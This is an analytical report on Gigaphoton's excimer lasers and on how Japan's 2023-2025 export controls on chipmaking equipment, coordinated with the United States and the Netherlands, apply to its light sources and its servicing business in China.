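# Gigaphoton and Japan's 2023 chip export controls: light sources, China and coordination with the United States and the Netherlands

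## Gigaphoton's light sources and the three-country restrictions on chip tools

Gigaphoton Inc. is a Japanese company that makes light sources for lithography scanners, the machines that project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Its main product is the excimer laser, which produces ultraviolet light from short-lived molecules of a noble gas and a halogen. Komatsu, better known for construction machinery, and the lamp maker Ushio set up the company in August 2000, and Komatsu has owned all of it since 2011. Its headquarters are in Oyama, in Tochigi Prefecture north of Tokyo. Gigaphoton's *Company Profile* lists a workforce of 1,426 in March 2026.

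Between October 2022 and September 2023, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands each began requiring export licences for more of their advanced chipmaking equipment. The US rules singled out China, while the Japanese and Dutch governments described theirs as neutral between countries. Advanced chips are used to train and run AI models. In *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, the think tank IAPS expects China's output of AI chips in 2026 to be only 1 to 2% of that of US companies. It attributes much of the gap to the equipment controls and adds that China still depends on stockpiled imports for lithography. Lithography scanners need a light source, and Gigaphoton, based in Oyama, makes lasers for this purpose.

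### What the light source does

In a deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanner, the kind that uses Gigaphoton's lasers, light passes through a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and a lens projects the pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its size. According to Silicon Almanac's *Writing with light*, the light changes photoresist, a light-sensitive film, so that the exposed areas wash away and the rest acts as a stencil for etching or depositing metal. Each exposure covers 26 by 33 mm, and a 300 mm wafer takes about 91 exposures. A chip goes through the whole cycle several tens of times.

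The light source sets the wavelength, which limits how fine a pattern the scanner can print. *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the relation as CD = k1 × λ / NA. CD is the smallest printable feature, λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the lens can collect. The factor k1 depends on the manufacturing process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The last column below gives CD at that limit.

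| Light | Wavelength | Highest lens aperture (NA) | Finest feature in one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krypton fluoride (KrF) | 248 nm | 0.93 | 67 nm |
| Argon fluoride (ArF), dry | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm |
| Argon fluoride (ArF), immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |

An immersion scanner has water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture above 1, the limit in air. The laser's wavelength is the same as in a dry scanner. Immersion requires a more powerful and steadier laser, but the finer pattern comes from the optics.

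Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth that of ArF light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV scanners. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML as the largest supplier of chipmaking equipment, with revenue of $27.5 billion that year.

Chipmakers without EUV can get below the single-exposure limit by patterning one layer in several steps. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, reached the 7 nm generation this way with immersion scanners. ("7 nm" names a generation, not a measurement; the finest metal lines on TSMC's version repeat every 40 nm, according to SemiAnalysis.) Immersion scanners therefore became the main subject of the negotiations in 2023.

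### Gigaphoton and Cymer

Gigaphoton's only rival worldwide in lithography lasers is Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML owns, according to *サステナブルなギガフォトンのビジネスモデル* ("Gigaphoton's sustainable business model") by Gigaphoton's head of corporate planning (高久, 2025). ASML also buys lasers from Gigaphoton, as do Canon and Nikon, and all three build them into scanners. Chipmakers that buy the scanners pay Gigaphoton directly for the lasers' upkeep, based on how much light they use.

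The market for lithography light sources is small, although the whole chip industry relies on them. 高久 puts it at $0.35 billion, against $10 billion for scanners, and puts Gigaphoton's cumulative shipments at 2,500 units by 2025.

The two firms' current shares of that market are unclear, and the 2025 presentation gives no percentages. An interview in Tochigi Prefecture's *Gigaphoton Inc* puts the company's worldwide share at a few percent in 2000, 10% in 2003 and almost 50% in 2010, and Gigaphoton's own timeline claims 65% for 2015. Those figures come from the company and are more than a decade old. They support describing Gigaphoton as one of two large suppliers, but they don't establish which one leads now.

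Gigaphoton (2026) also announced work in August on a compact EUV light source for inspecting EUV masks. The company does not develop EUV sources for the scanners that print chips, so the scanner controls affect it through its DUV light sources.

### The US rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted China's access to advanced computing chips, to goods for supercomputers and to the means of making advanced chips at home. The thresholds for chipmaking appear in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022):

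- logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nm or below;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

An exporter needs a licence to send US-controlled items to a plant in China that makes such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes denial if a Chinese company owns the plant and decides case by case if a multinational owns it. US persons also need a licence to support production there. The equipment restrictions took effect immediately, and the rest of the rule followed in stages up to 21 October. The Federal Register published the rule on 13 October as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

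The rule combined a list control with an end-user control. A list control requires a licence for specified items, and BIS wrote a new list of 11 kinds of equipment that serve only advanced chips. An end-user control applies because of who will receive an item or how it will be used, and this one also required a licence for ordinary equipment if it was going to an advanced plant. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in early 2023, gives SMIC as an example. SMIC's 14 nm plants faced refusal on both kinds of equipment, while its 28 nm plants could still buy ordinary tools.

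BIS also claimed authority over some foreign-made goods. According to its summary of the rule, this covered only advanced computing items, supercomputer uses and 28 Chinese entities already on a US blacklist, so most foreign chip tools were not covered. ASML said publicly that it could ship everything except EUV scanners to China from the Netherlands because its systems contained limited US technology. SemiAnalysis doubted this, since ASML does its light-source engineering at Cymer in San Diego, but noted that the US government had chosen to use diplomacy rather than force ASML to comply.

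Without matching Dutch and Japanese controls, the US rules had two weaknesses. The first was that Dutch and Japanese firms could replace US suppliers in China. US firms dominated several categories of equipment, and Dutch and Japanese firms had stayed out of them because developing a new product line would cost billions for a small share of the market. CSIS argued that once US firms had to leave China, the same investment would bring a monopoly in a large and growing market, which the newcomers could later use to displace US firms elsewhere. It estimated that China would need decades to replace the US equipment alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. CSIS gives no worked example to support the shorter figure, but the incentive it describes is plausible. The US toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA were already complaining that ASM International of the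 Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan would take their sales.

The other weakness was lithography, where the United States had little to withhold. Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99% of the world market for scanners and steppers (an older design of the same machine) in 2019. The US government had already persuaded the Dutch government in July 2019 to cancel a licence for an EUV scanner bound for SMIC, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, but DUV scanners remained on sale.

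### The January 2023 understanding

In late January 2023 the three governments reached an agreement that none of them published. Officials told CSIS that "understanding" described it better than "deal", because details were still open. SemiAnalysis called the agreement verbal. CSIS attributed the secrecy to fear of Chinese retaliation.

The US government wanted its partners to keep their firms from filling the gaps that US suppliers had left and from selling China advanced lithography equipment. CSIS inferred both aims from the October rules, and people with knowledge of the talks confirmed to it that the understanding covered both. The Dutch government wanted a narrow measure that, as its trade minister later put it, closed "the most important vulnerabilities" without disrupting chip production worldwide. Japanese officials wanted to control goods without naming a country. In Reuters' *As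 Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China* (July 2023), one official said that Japan cannot sanction a country unless it is involved in a conflict, and another feared that China might retaliate by banning Japanese electric cars.

CSIS inferred that the three countries probably drew the line in lithography between dry and immersion ArF. A US national commission on AI had recommended that line in 2021, and the Chinese scanner maker SMEE was already marketing KrF and dry ArF machines, though inferior ones. SemiAnalysis also understood that the restrictions affected only immersion scanners, and thought this too lenient. It calculated that quadruple patterning on a dry ArF scanner could produce the 40 nm line spacing of a 7 nm process, and that the better KrF scanners could manage a 14 nm process. It also estimated that even doubling lithography costs would add only about 19% to the price of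 a 14 nm wafer, which Chinese subsidies could absorb.

CSIS answered that such methods might work in theory but would hardly produce advanced chips at a competitive quantity, quality and price. The formula is not enough to determine whether this is right, because quadruple patterning also depends on how accurately a scanner aligns one layer with another. SemiAnalysis mentions alignment but does not say what accuracy each generation needs.

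The two accounts disagree on whether the understanding covered components, the question closest to Gigaphoton, and neither had a text to work from. CSIS thought it likely covered components for advanced lithography equipment. CSIS also named light sources among the parts that SMEE would struggle to obtain after the US government blacklisted the company in December 2022. SemiAnalysis saw no restriction on components and called the omission a significant hole, along with the lack of any limit on servicing.

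### The Dutch and Japanese rules

Countries usually coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members agree on a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses. In practice, the list's lithography entry covered only EUV scanners, and any change needs the consensus of all members, including Russia. The Netherlands and Japan therefore each amended their national rules.

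The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the plan to parliament on 8 March 2023. The government published the order on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September. The plan needed only a ministerial order, although ASML had expected it to require a law passed by parliament. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), the measure was "country-neutral" and was introduced on national security grounds. Exporters need a licence to send listed equipment out of the European Union but not to transfer it within the EU, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment* (2023). The order, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), also lets the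 minister withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy.

Japan moved faster. Its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which issues export licences, published a draft on 31 March 2023, took comments until 29 April and issued the final text on 23 May. The rules took effect on 23 July. They added 23 categories of equipment, including immersion scanners, to the 10 that Japan already controlled. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported that exports to China would need individual licences, while exports to 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, would follow a simpler procedure.

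### Tokyo's account and the evidence of US pressure

When the draft came out, a reporter asked the METI minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, whether Japan had China in mind. Nishimura replied that Japan had no particular country in mind and that the measure was "not intended to keep step with" the American measure of October, because the content was different (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)*, 2023).

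Japan's controls apply to listed items sent to any destination, whereas the US rules target China and add end-user controls. Japan did not adopt the US presumption of denial, and an official told Reuters that it would allow exports whenever possible. CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023) adds that Japanese law does not cover goods re-exported from a second country or stop Japanese engineers living abroad from working for Chinese chipmakers.

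Most other accounts attribute the rules to US pressure. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), by the lawyers Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, says that the United States asked Japan and the Netherlands for similar restrictions and that both tightened their rules as a result. The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* (2023) describes months of US lobbying and an agreement in principle before the draft appeared. Jiji wrote that Japan had aligned itself with the United States, and its headline says the rules were made with exports to China in mind. Nishimura's remarks partly support these accounts. The minister cited other countries' recent controls among the reasons for the measure and said Japan had chosen it in light of talks with the United States and the Netherlands.

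The most telling evidence may come from CISTEC, the Japanese industry body for export control. In its comment on the draft, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023), CISTEC welcomed the measure as a first step in coordination among like-minded countries, but said it was somewhat puzzled that the official explanation did not match that description. It traced the idea to a Japanese advisory panel, which had proposed in June 2021 that a few countries with the technology and a shared purpose should act together. The idea was therefore under discussion in Tokyo more than a year before the US rules.

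Given the sequence of events and the confirmed January understanding, it is very unlikely that Japan would have acted when it did without the American request. Nishimura's denial is weak evidence against this, since Tokyo had legal and diplomatic reasons to avoid naming China. The denial is much better evidence that Japan kept control of the form of its rules and of its licensing decisions. Japan also influenced American policy. By July 2023, Reuters reported, the Biden administration was preparing to revise its own October 2022 rules, in part to match Japan's broader list of tools.

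## What Japan's July 2023 rules control and whether they reach a light source

In July 2023 Japan added 23 categories of equipment to its export control list, and none of them is a light source. A light source may still need a licence, because the rules also cover parts and accessories of listed equipment and because METI added an entry in 2025 for equipment that upgrades scanners. Neither METI nor Gigaphoton appears to have stated publicly how the rules apply to light sources, so the answer has to come from the wording of the rules, and some of it is uncertain.

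### The 23 categories

METI's summary of the rules sorts the categories of equipment by chipmaking step. The examples below come from the legal text, METI's order of 23 May 2023.

| Step | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Tools that strip polymer residue and copper oxide in a vacuum |
| Deposition (adding thin films) | 11 | Tools that plate cobalt onto a wafer |
| Annealing (heat treatment) | 1 | Vacuum tools that make copper wiring flow and close its gaps |
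| Lithography | 4 | Immersion scanners |
| Etching (removing material) | 3 | Tools that etch silicon-germanium at least 100 times as readily as silicon |
| Inspection | 1 | Tools that check EUV masks |

Many entries have a technical threshold that excludes ordinary machines that do the same job. One etching entry, for instance, covers only tools that can cut features less than 100 nm wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide.

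The four lithography entries cover:

- scanners and steppers with a wavelength of 193 nm or more that meet a resolution threshold;
- equipment for making EUV pellicles, the framed films that keep particles off a mask;
- EUV pellicles themselves;
- equipment for coating, baking or developing photoresist made for EUV.

Gigaphoton's DUV lasers go into the machines that the scanner entry describes. The other three entries concern EUV supplies and the equipment for making or processing them.

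### Which scanners meet the threshold

The scanner entry uses the resolution formula given earlier, with the constant fixed at 0.25. The exporter multiplies the wavelength in nanometres by 0.25 and divides by the lens's numerical aperture. In the 2023 version, a scanner needed a licence if the result was 45 or less. Japan already had an entry with the same threshold but a constant of 0.35, and that entry remains in force.

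| Scanner | Aperture | Result with 0.25 (2023 entry) | Result with 0.35 (older entry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArF immersion | 1.35 | 35.7: listed | 50.0: not listed |
| ArF dry | 0.93 | 51.9: not listed | 72.6: not listed |
| KrF | 0.93 | 66.7: not listed | 93.3: not listed |

A dry ArF scanner cannot meet the threshold, because even at an aperture of 1, the limit in air, the formula gives 48.25. An ArF scanner needs an aperture of at least 1.07, which only immersion allows. The entry therefore singles out immersion scanners, although it does not use the word "immersion". Under the older formula, a scanner needed an aperture of about 1.5, so immersion scanners stayed off the list until 2023.

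METI narrowed the entry in 2024 by adding a limit based on overlay, the accuracy with which a scanner places one pattern on top of another. CISTEC had asked for this in April 2023. Since 8 September 2024, a scanner has needed a licence under this entry only if its maximum overlay error is also 2.4 nm or less when the same machine prints both patterns. Immersion scanners with poorer overlay therefore came off the list. Both conditions were still in the text that CISTEC reproduced in April 2026. In its slides on the 2024 change, METI attributes the revisions to the chip-tool entries to other countries' recent controls and the need for a level playing field.

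### Licences and linked controls

The rules apply to every destination, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* points out, but the type of licence varies with the destination. Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* describes three:

- An individual licence covers a single transaction. The exporter tells METI who the end user is and how the goods will travel, and submits documents such as contracts and plant layouts.
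- A general bulk licence covers many transactions with destinations such as the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan.
- A specific bulk licence is available for other destinations, including China, but only for sales to the same counterparty within a continuing business relationship.

Exporters must have an established internal compliance system to get either kind of bulk licence.

Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) is less permissive about China, warning that bulk licences may not be allowed, so exporters would have to apply for each shipment. The two accounts may be compatible, because Deloitte defines bulk licences as "general or special general" ones and does not discuss the specific kind. Jiji Press also expected individual licences for China. In 2023, a company selling to a Chinese chipmaker should therefore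 have expected to apply case by case, though a specific bulk licence might have been possible for a regular customer. METI has since revised the special general and specific bulk licences, effective 14 February 2026, so some details in the 2023 descriptions may be out of date.

METI also requires a licence for software designed for using the listed tools, and for the technology needed to design or manufacture them. "Technology" means technical knowledge, including software, that someone passes to a foreign recipient. METI's summary does not mention knowledge of how to repair a tool.

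Japan does not normally require a second licence for re-exports. According to Hogan Lovells, METI can instead make a "goodwill agreement" under which the exporter reports any re-export. METI also decides case by case whether a re-export of chipmaking equipment requires an application.

Exporting without a required licence can lead to up to ten years in prison. A company can be fined up to 1 billion yen, or five times the value of the goods if that is more, and banned from exporting for up to three years. Exporters that are unsure whether they need a licence commonly consult METI informally. Gigaphoton may therefore have received an answer from METI about its lasers that neither has published.

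### The 2025 entry for scanner upgrades

METI's order of 3 April 2025 added an entry that matters more to a laser maker than anything in the 2023 list. Since 28 May 2025, exporters have needed a licence for equipment designed or modified to work in or with a DUV immersion scanner and do either of the following:

- bring the scanner's resolution figure down to 45 or less and its overlay to 2.4 nm or less;
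- raise the number of wafers per hour that a listed scanner processes by an average of at least 1%.

METI's slides on the 2025 change describe this as equipment for upgrading exposure apparatus. The slides imply that the equipment must do both, but the order, which is binding, requires only one. Under METI's interpretation, a scanner upgraded to the listed performance also counts as listed for the throughput test.

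A more powerful laser can deliver the required light in less time, which may let the scanner process more wafers. If Gigaphoton designed a laser or upgrade kit to do this for a listed scanner, and the gain was 1% or more, the entry would very probably apply. It would apply to the laser as equipment in its own right, so the laser would not have to qualify as a "part".

Improvements in reliability are harder to classify. The order measures average wafers per hour over "any time interval". A laser that needs fewer maintenance stops could raise the monthly average without making the scanner run faster. The wording seems broad enough to include such a gain, but METI may have meant only the scanner's running speed.

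An ordinary replacement is less likely to be covered, because a new laser with the same specification as the old one restores the scanner's throughput and is not designed to increase it. However, the order does not specify the baseline for measuring an increase, which could matter if the old laser had lost power with age.

Some of the other 2025 additions follow US rules closely. CISTEC (2026) prints a US entry for wafer-inspection equipment beside its Japanese counterpart, with a warning that the two may not match exactly. Both entries cover tools that detect defects of 21 nm or less on wafers of 300 mm or more, and both list a light source with a wavelength below 400 nm as one qualifying feature. METI defines that light source as one used for inspection, so the Japanese entry does not cover a scanner's laser.

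In the next round of amendments, in November 2025, METI listed three new items, including machines for synthesising peptides, but no lithography equipment. The scanner and upgrade entries were unchanged in April 2026.

### Catch-all controls

Goods outside the list can still need a licence under Japan's catch-all end-user controls. METI (2025) issued a reform of these controls on 9 April 2025, which took effect on 9 October. For exports to most countries, the reform requires a licence for certain dual-use goods and technology if they may be used to develop conventional weapons or for related purposes. Exports to "Group A", which includes the United States and most European countries, need a licence only if METI notifies the exporter of a risk involving conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. METI says the main purpose of the Group A provision is to prevent diversion to other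 destinations.

In both cases, a licence is required only if there is a link to weapons, whereas under the US rules of October 2022 it is enough that a Chinese plant makes advanced chips. An unlisted light source could therefore go to a commercial chipmaker in China without a licence, unless the exporter or METI had reason to suspect a military use. METI's announcement also limits the reform to "certain" goods without naming them, so it is unclear whether they include lithography lasers.

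### A light source inside a scanner exported from Japan

When a Japanese manufacturer exports a complete immersion scanner, it needs a licence if the scanner is within both the resolution and overlay limits, and that licence also covers the laser inside. Dry ArF and KrF scanners do not meet the threshold, and neither do immersion scanners with overlay above 2.4 nm. These conclusions follow directly from the entry and are close to certain. If the laser ships separately, the exporter may have to assess it as a part.

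The catch-all controls could still apply to an unlisted scanner, but only on suspicion of weapons use. A Gigaphoton laser in the scanner would make no obvious difference to that assessment.

### A light source shipped alone to China

The heading above the equipment entries covers the listed machines "or parts or accessories of these". CISTEC advises exporters to check a part under the entry for the equipment it belongs to. But METI's official interpretation excludes any part or accessory that "can be used for other purposes".

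Much of Gigaphoton's range therefore falls outside the parts rule. KrF lasers, and ArF lasers made for dry scanners, go into scanners that are not listed. A laser for a listed immersion scanner is the difficult case, because whether the rule covers it depends on what counts as another purpose.

If the laser also fits a dry ArF scanner, which uses the same wavelength, then on a literal reading it needs no licence as a part, because running an unlisted machine is a purpose other than serving a listed one. METI could answer that printing chips is the same purpose in either machine, and that the exception is for general goods such as pumps or cables. The interpretation does not define the phrase. CISTEC raised a similar question in 2023 when it asked METI whether two of the EUV entries excluded equipment that also handles ArF work. Exporters were evidently unsure how to treat even complete machines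 that had more than one purpose.

The literal reading seems somewhat stronger, since METI wrote the exception without limiting it to general goods. Under that reading, a laser that works only with listed immersion scanners probably needs a licence, while one that also works with unlisted scanners probably does not. The 2024 overlay limit makes it more likely that a laser works with both, because some immersion scanners are now unlisted too. Confidence in both licensing conclusions is moderate, and a private ruling from METI could overturn either.

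The rule does not distinguish between new units and spares, and it does not address parts of a part. A replacement chamber, in which the laser's gas produces the light, is plainly part of the laser, but it is less clear whether it counts as part of the scanner. If it does, the question of whether it has other purposes arises again.

The list could cover a light source in two other ways. First, it has separate, older entries for lasers themselves, which would apply regardless of the scanner. Whether any Gigaphoton model meets one depends on its specifications and remains unresolved, but the 2023 order did not change those entries, so it added no new requirement under them. Second, the category for tools designed to inspect EUV masks could cover the compact EUV source that Gigaphoton announced in August 2026, because a light source with no other use would probably count as part of such a tool.

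If no list entry applies, a laser going to a Chinese chip plant would need a licence only under the catch-all controls, and only if there were a link to weapons.

### A light source shipped to the Netherlands for an ASML scanner

The list also covers exports to the Netherlands, so the uncertainty over parts is the same as for China. The 2025 upgrade entry applies too if the laser is designed to improve a scanner's throughput. But the consequences of control are much lighter than for China, because a general bulk licence can cover repeated shipments. For a company with an established compliance system, the difference between a controlled and an uncontrolled laser would be mostly administrative.

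Japan does not normally require a re-export licence when ASML builds the laser into a scanner and sells it to a Chinese customer. The Dutch government decides whether ASML can export the scanner. Because Japan has no general re-export rule, the same would normally apply to a laser that ASML held in stock and later sent to China as a spare. Gigaphoton could rely less on this if it knew from the start that a particular unit was going to China, since METI might then treat China as the real destination.

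METI can intervene through the catch-all controls for Group A if it suspects diversion to a weapons programme. A sale to ASML would not normally raise that concern.

### Know-how carried by an engineer

The technology control linked to the 2023 list covers design and manufacture, so routine servicing of a laser in China appears to fall outside it. An engineer who installs, adjusts or repairs a laser uses technical knowledge but does not usually teach the customer how to design or manufacture one.

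Two other Japanese controls support this reading. One, included in METI's 2025 slides, covers materials that absorb radio waves or infrared light and expressly extends to knowledge of installation, maintenance and repair. METI evidently names these activities when it wants to control them. The other, introduced in 2024, covers technology for making gate-all-around transistors, an advanced design in which the gate surrounds the current-carrying channel, but excludes technology for qualifying or maintaining tools. Together, these examples make it fairly likely that an engineer needs no licence for hands-on servicing alone, though neither settles the question for scanners.

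If the engineer brings a replacement part, the part is an export of goods, and the tests for parts and upgrades apply to it. Drawings that would let a customer make a controlled part could count as manufacturing technology. Software designed for using a listed scanner needs a licence, but it is unclear whether this includes software that controls only the laser. The catch-all controls cover technology as well as goods, so knowledge that is not on the list could still need a licence if it might contribute to weapons.

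## Gigaphoton's sales and servicing in China

Gigaphoton services its lasers in China through a local company, and in 2018 it claimed 70% of the Chinese market. It does not appear to have published a newer share, and Komatsu reports Gigaphoton's revenue without a figure for China. The effect of the 2023 controls on this business can therefore be judged only from Gigaphoton's worldwide revenue and the experience of other suppliers.

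### Offices and market share

Gigaphoton (2018) dates its expansion into China to the second half of the 1990s, when the laser business still belonged to Komatsu. Scientech, an agent, later serviced the lasers there through its Shanghai arm. When Scientech's contract expired, Gigaphoton moved the work and Scientech's laser engineers to Komatsu's regional headquarters company in China (Gigaphoton, 2013).

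In February 2016 Gigaphoton announced support bases in Dalian and Xiamen. According to *Gigaphoton Expands with 2 Chinese Support Bases* (2016), its president at the time, Hitoshi Tomaru, attributed the expansion to rapid growth in the Chinese market. The company also cited new plants by foreign and Chinese chipmakers, and a shift from logic and analog chips towards mass production of memory.

A year later China was one of the company's two priorities for its lithography business. In a presentation to Komatsu's investors, a Gigaphoton director linked the growth to Beijing's 2014 plan for the chip industry and to a state-backed investment fund that had grown from ¥2 trillion to ¥18 trillion (榎波 2017, *ギガフォトンについて*, "About Gigaphoton"). Gigaphoton planned to expand from 6 service sites in 2016 to 11 by March 2018. In August 2017 it opened a training centre inside a Komatsu factory in Changzhou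 so that new service engineers could start work sooner.

Gigaphoton claimed a 70% share in China in a May 2018 press release, which also listed ten support offices and one training centre. A footnote describes the share as an estimate from Gigaphoton's own analysis. The company did not specify whether it meant lasers sold in a year, lasers in use or revenue. It credited the share to years of support for an "ever growing installed base", which may mean it was counting lasers in use. Gigaphoton had claimed 65% worldwide for 2015, so by its own account its position in China was only slightly stronger than elsewhere. It expected its Chinese share to keep rising, especially in lasers for immersion scanners. Japan began requiring export licences for those scanners in 2023.

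In November 2019 the company set up Gigaphoton China as a subsidiary of Komatsu's Chinese headquarters company. Gigaphoton (2019) said it wanted to expand the business and strengthen governance. It was still seeking Chinese customers in 2023, when it announced a booth at the Semicon China trade fair in Shanghai (Gigaphoton 2023). The fair closed three weeks before Japan's export controls took effect.

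Gigaphoton says little about those customers. Its 2017 and 2025 presentations list chipmakers that buy its servicing, including Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, but no Chinese ones. All three have plants in China, so some of Gigaphoton's work there may be for foreign-owned plants, which the US rules of October 2022 treated more leniently than Chinese-owned ones. The only Chinese customer that 榎波 names is BOE, a display panel maker, which buys parts for a different kind of Gigaphoton laser, used to heat-treat silicon on glass.

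### Why the lasers need regular parts

An excimer laser emits light in pulses, up to 6,000 a second in the ArF model that 榎波 describes. Each pulse comes from an electric discharge through the gas in the discharge chamber, and these discharges slowly erode the electrodes. The light also wears out the optics, including the line-narrowing module, which holds the laser to a precise wavelength. In the same model, 95% of the light's energy falls within a band 0.25 picometres wide, about one part in 770,000 of the wavelength. The scanner's lens focuses sharply only within such a narrow band, so a worn module can blur the pattern on the wafer.

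Laser makers measure the life of these parts in pulses. Gigaphoton's engineers reported a chamber maintenance interval of more than 15 billion pulses for an early ArF laser and 40 billion for a later model that fires 6,000 times a second. They have since developed a chamber with a new type of electrode that lasts 1.3 times as long as a conventional one. *Contributing to sustainability delivers maximizing availability by the latest light source* (2023) reports that Gigaphoton's newer ArF lasers go 20% longer between replacements of consumable parts.

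Converting pulses into calendar time means assuming how often the laser fires, because it pauses while the scanner moves and changes wafers. The table uses 6,000 pulses a second. Its last column assumes that the 1.3-fold gain applies to a chamber rated for 40 billion pulses.

| Share of the time the laser is firing | Chamber life at 40 billion pulses | Chamber life at 52 billion pulses |
|---|---|---|
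| 100% | 77 days | 100 days |
| 50% | 154 days | 201 days |
| 25% | 309 days | 401 days |

A chamber would need replacing after several months in a busy plant, or after about a year if the laser is idle most of the time. Gigaphoton's ArF lasers for immersion scanners have two chambers each.

The fee chipmakers pay for each pulse includes replacement parts, according to 高久, and Gigaphoton guarantees a level of uptime in return. A part that lasts longer saves Gigaphoton money without reducing what it earns per pulse, which is why it works to extend chamber life.

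Gigaphoton takes back worn modules, rebuilds them and ships them out as replacements. If it rebuilds them in Japan, every replacement for a Chinese plant is a new export, and Gigaphoton has to check each one against Japan's rules on parts. A change in those rules would affect it much more than a maker that sold its lasers with a lifetime supply of spares.

### What would happen if parts stopped arriving

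If a Chinese plant lost its supply of replacement parts, its scanners would probably keep working for a while. The plant could run a laser's chamber past its scheduled replacement and accept less stable light, with more downtime and more faulty chips. Eventually the laser would no longer meet the scanner's requirements, and the scanner would have to stop. This is an inference from how the laser works, not from a recorded case.

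Losing the engineers would also harm a plant, even one with spare parts. An engineer has to predict how a particular laser will perform, how its worn parts affect one another, and when to replace each of them. Replacing a part too early wastes it, and replacing it too late risks an unplanned stop.

Chinese chipmakers do not appear to have disclosed how many laser modules they hold. A plant has little reason to keep many if its contract has Gigaphoton supply them as needed. But Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that Chinese chipmakers have been stockpiling foreign equipment, including ASML scanners, and a plant with idle scanners could strip their lasers for parts. Based on the figures in the table, one spare set of chambers would keep a laser running for a few months to about a year, though other worn parts might fail sooner.

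### Gigaphoton's revenue since the controls

Komatsu publishes Gigaphoton's worldwide sales. The figures below come from two of its results presentations, *2023年度第3四半期（4-12月）決算説明会* (2024) and *2024年度 決算説明会* (2025). Komatsu's financial years end in March, so the first nine months of the 2023 financial year, April to December, include the start of the Japanese controls in July.

| Period | Gigaphoton's sales | Change from a year earlier | Komatsu's explanation |
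|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2022 | ¥44.6 billion | | |
| April to December 2023 | ¥38.7 billion | −13.2% | Weak chip demand worldwide reduced maintenance sales |
| Year to March 2024 | ¥55.6 billion | | |
| Year to March 2025 | ¥59.8 billion | +7.6% | Maintenance sales recovered |
| Year to March 2026 (forecast, April 2025) | ¥68.1 billion | +13.8% | Market recovery, mainly in maintenance |

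The 2023 decline coincided with the new rules, but Komatsu's explanation fits the way Gigaphoton charges. When chipmakers print fewer wafers, their lasers fire fewer pulses and Gigaphoton's income drops immediately. Export controls would more likely have reduced sales of new lasers first, yet Komatsu singled out maintenance.

Maintenance also has a large effect on profit. Komatsu groups Gigaphoton with its presses and machine tools, and these businesses' combined profit fell by 64% in those nine months although their total sales rose. Komatsu blamed the loss of high-margin maintenance work. Profit fell by ¥10 billion, more than the ¥5.9 billion drop in Gigaphoton's sales, so either other costs also rose, or maintenance sales fell by more than ¥5.9 billion and higher sales of new lasers offset part of that drop.

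Komatsu's *Q4 FY2025 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) shows that the recovery has continued. It reports higher laser maintenance sales for the year to March 2026 and expects Komatsu's sales to the chip industry to rise again the following year as customers increase production. The controls therefore do not seem to have done lasting harm to Gigaphoton as a whole. They could still have reduced its business in China, but growth elsewhere would hide the loss in the overall figures, and Komatsu's regional breakdown covers only construction and mining machinery.

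The mix of lasers in use is another reason to expect a modest effect. Of the roughly 1,300 Gigaphoton lasers running worldwide in early 2017, 68% were KrF models and 8% were ArF models for dry scanners, according to 榎波. Japan's controls cover neither KrF scanners nor dry ArF scanners. Only 24% of the lasers served immersion scanners. That share may well have grown since, and it may have been different in China.

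### The experience of other toolmakers

The controls at first affected Japan's other toolmakers less than they had feared. Chinese chipmakers that could not buy advanced equipment bought large amounts of older equipment. Lim (2023) reported in *Japan's chipmaking companies can't quit the China chip market* that China supplied 43% of Tokyo Electron's sales in one quarter of 2023, up from 24% a year earlier. Kokusai Electric, which makes deposition equipment, expected China to provide just under half of its revenue, up from a historical 30%. Its chief executive said demand came from plants making chips at 28 nm and larger, and that small plants were "springing up like mushrooms".

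Some of this demand was stockpiling. China bought nearly $34 billion of chipmaking tools from Japan between 2020 and 2024, according to Nikkei Asia's tally of Chinese customs data. An executive at a Japanese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that Chinese customers were buying more than they needed while trying hard to replace their foreign suppliers.

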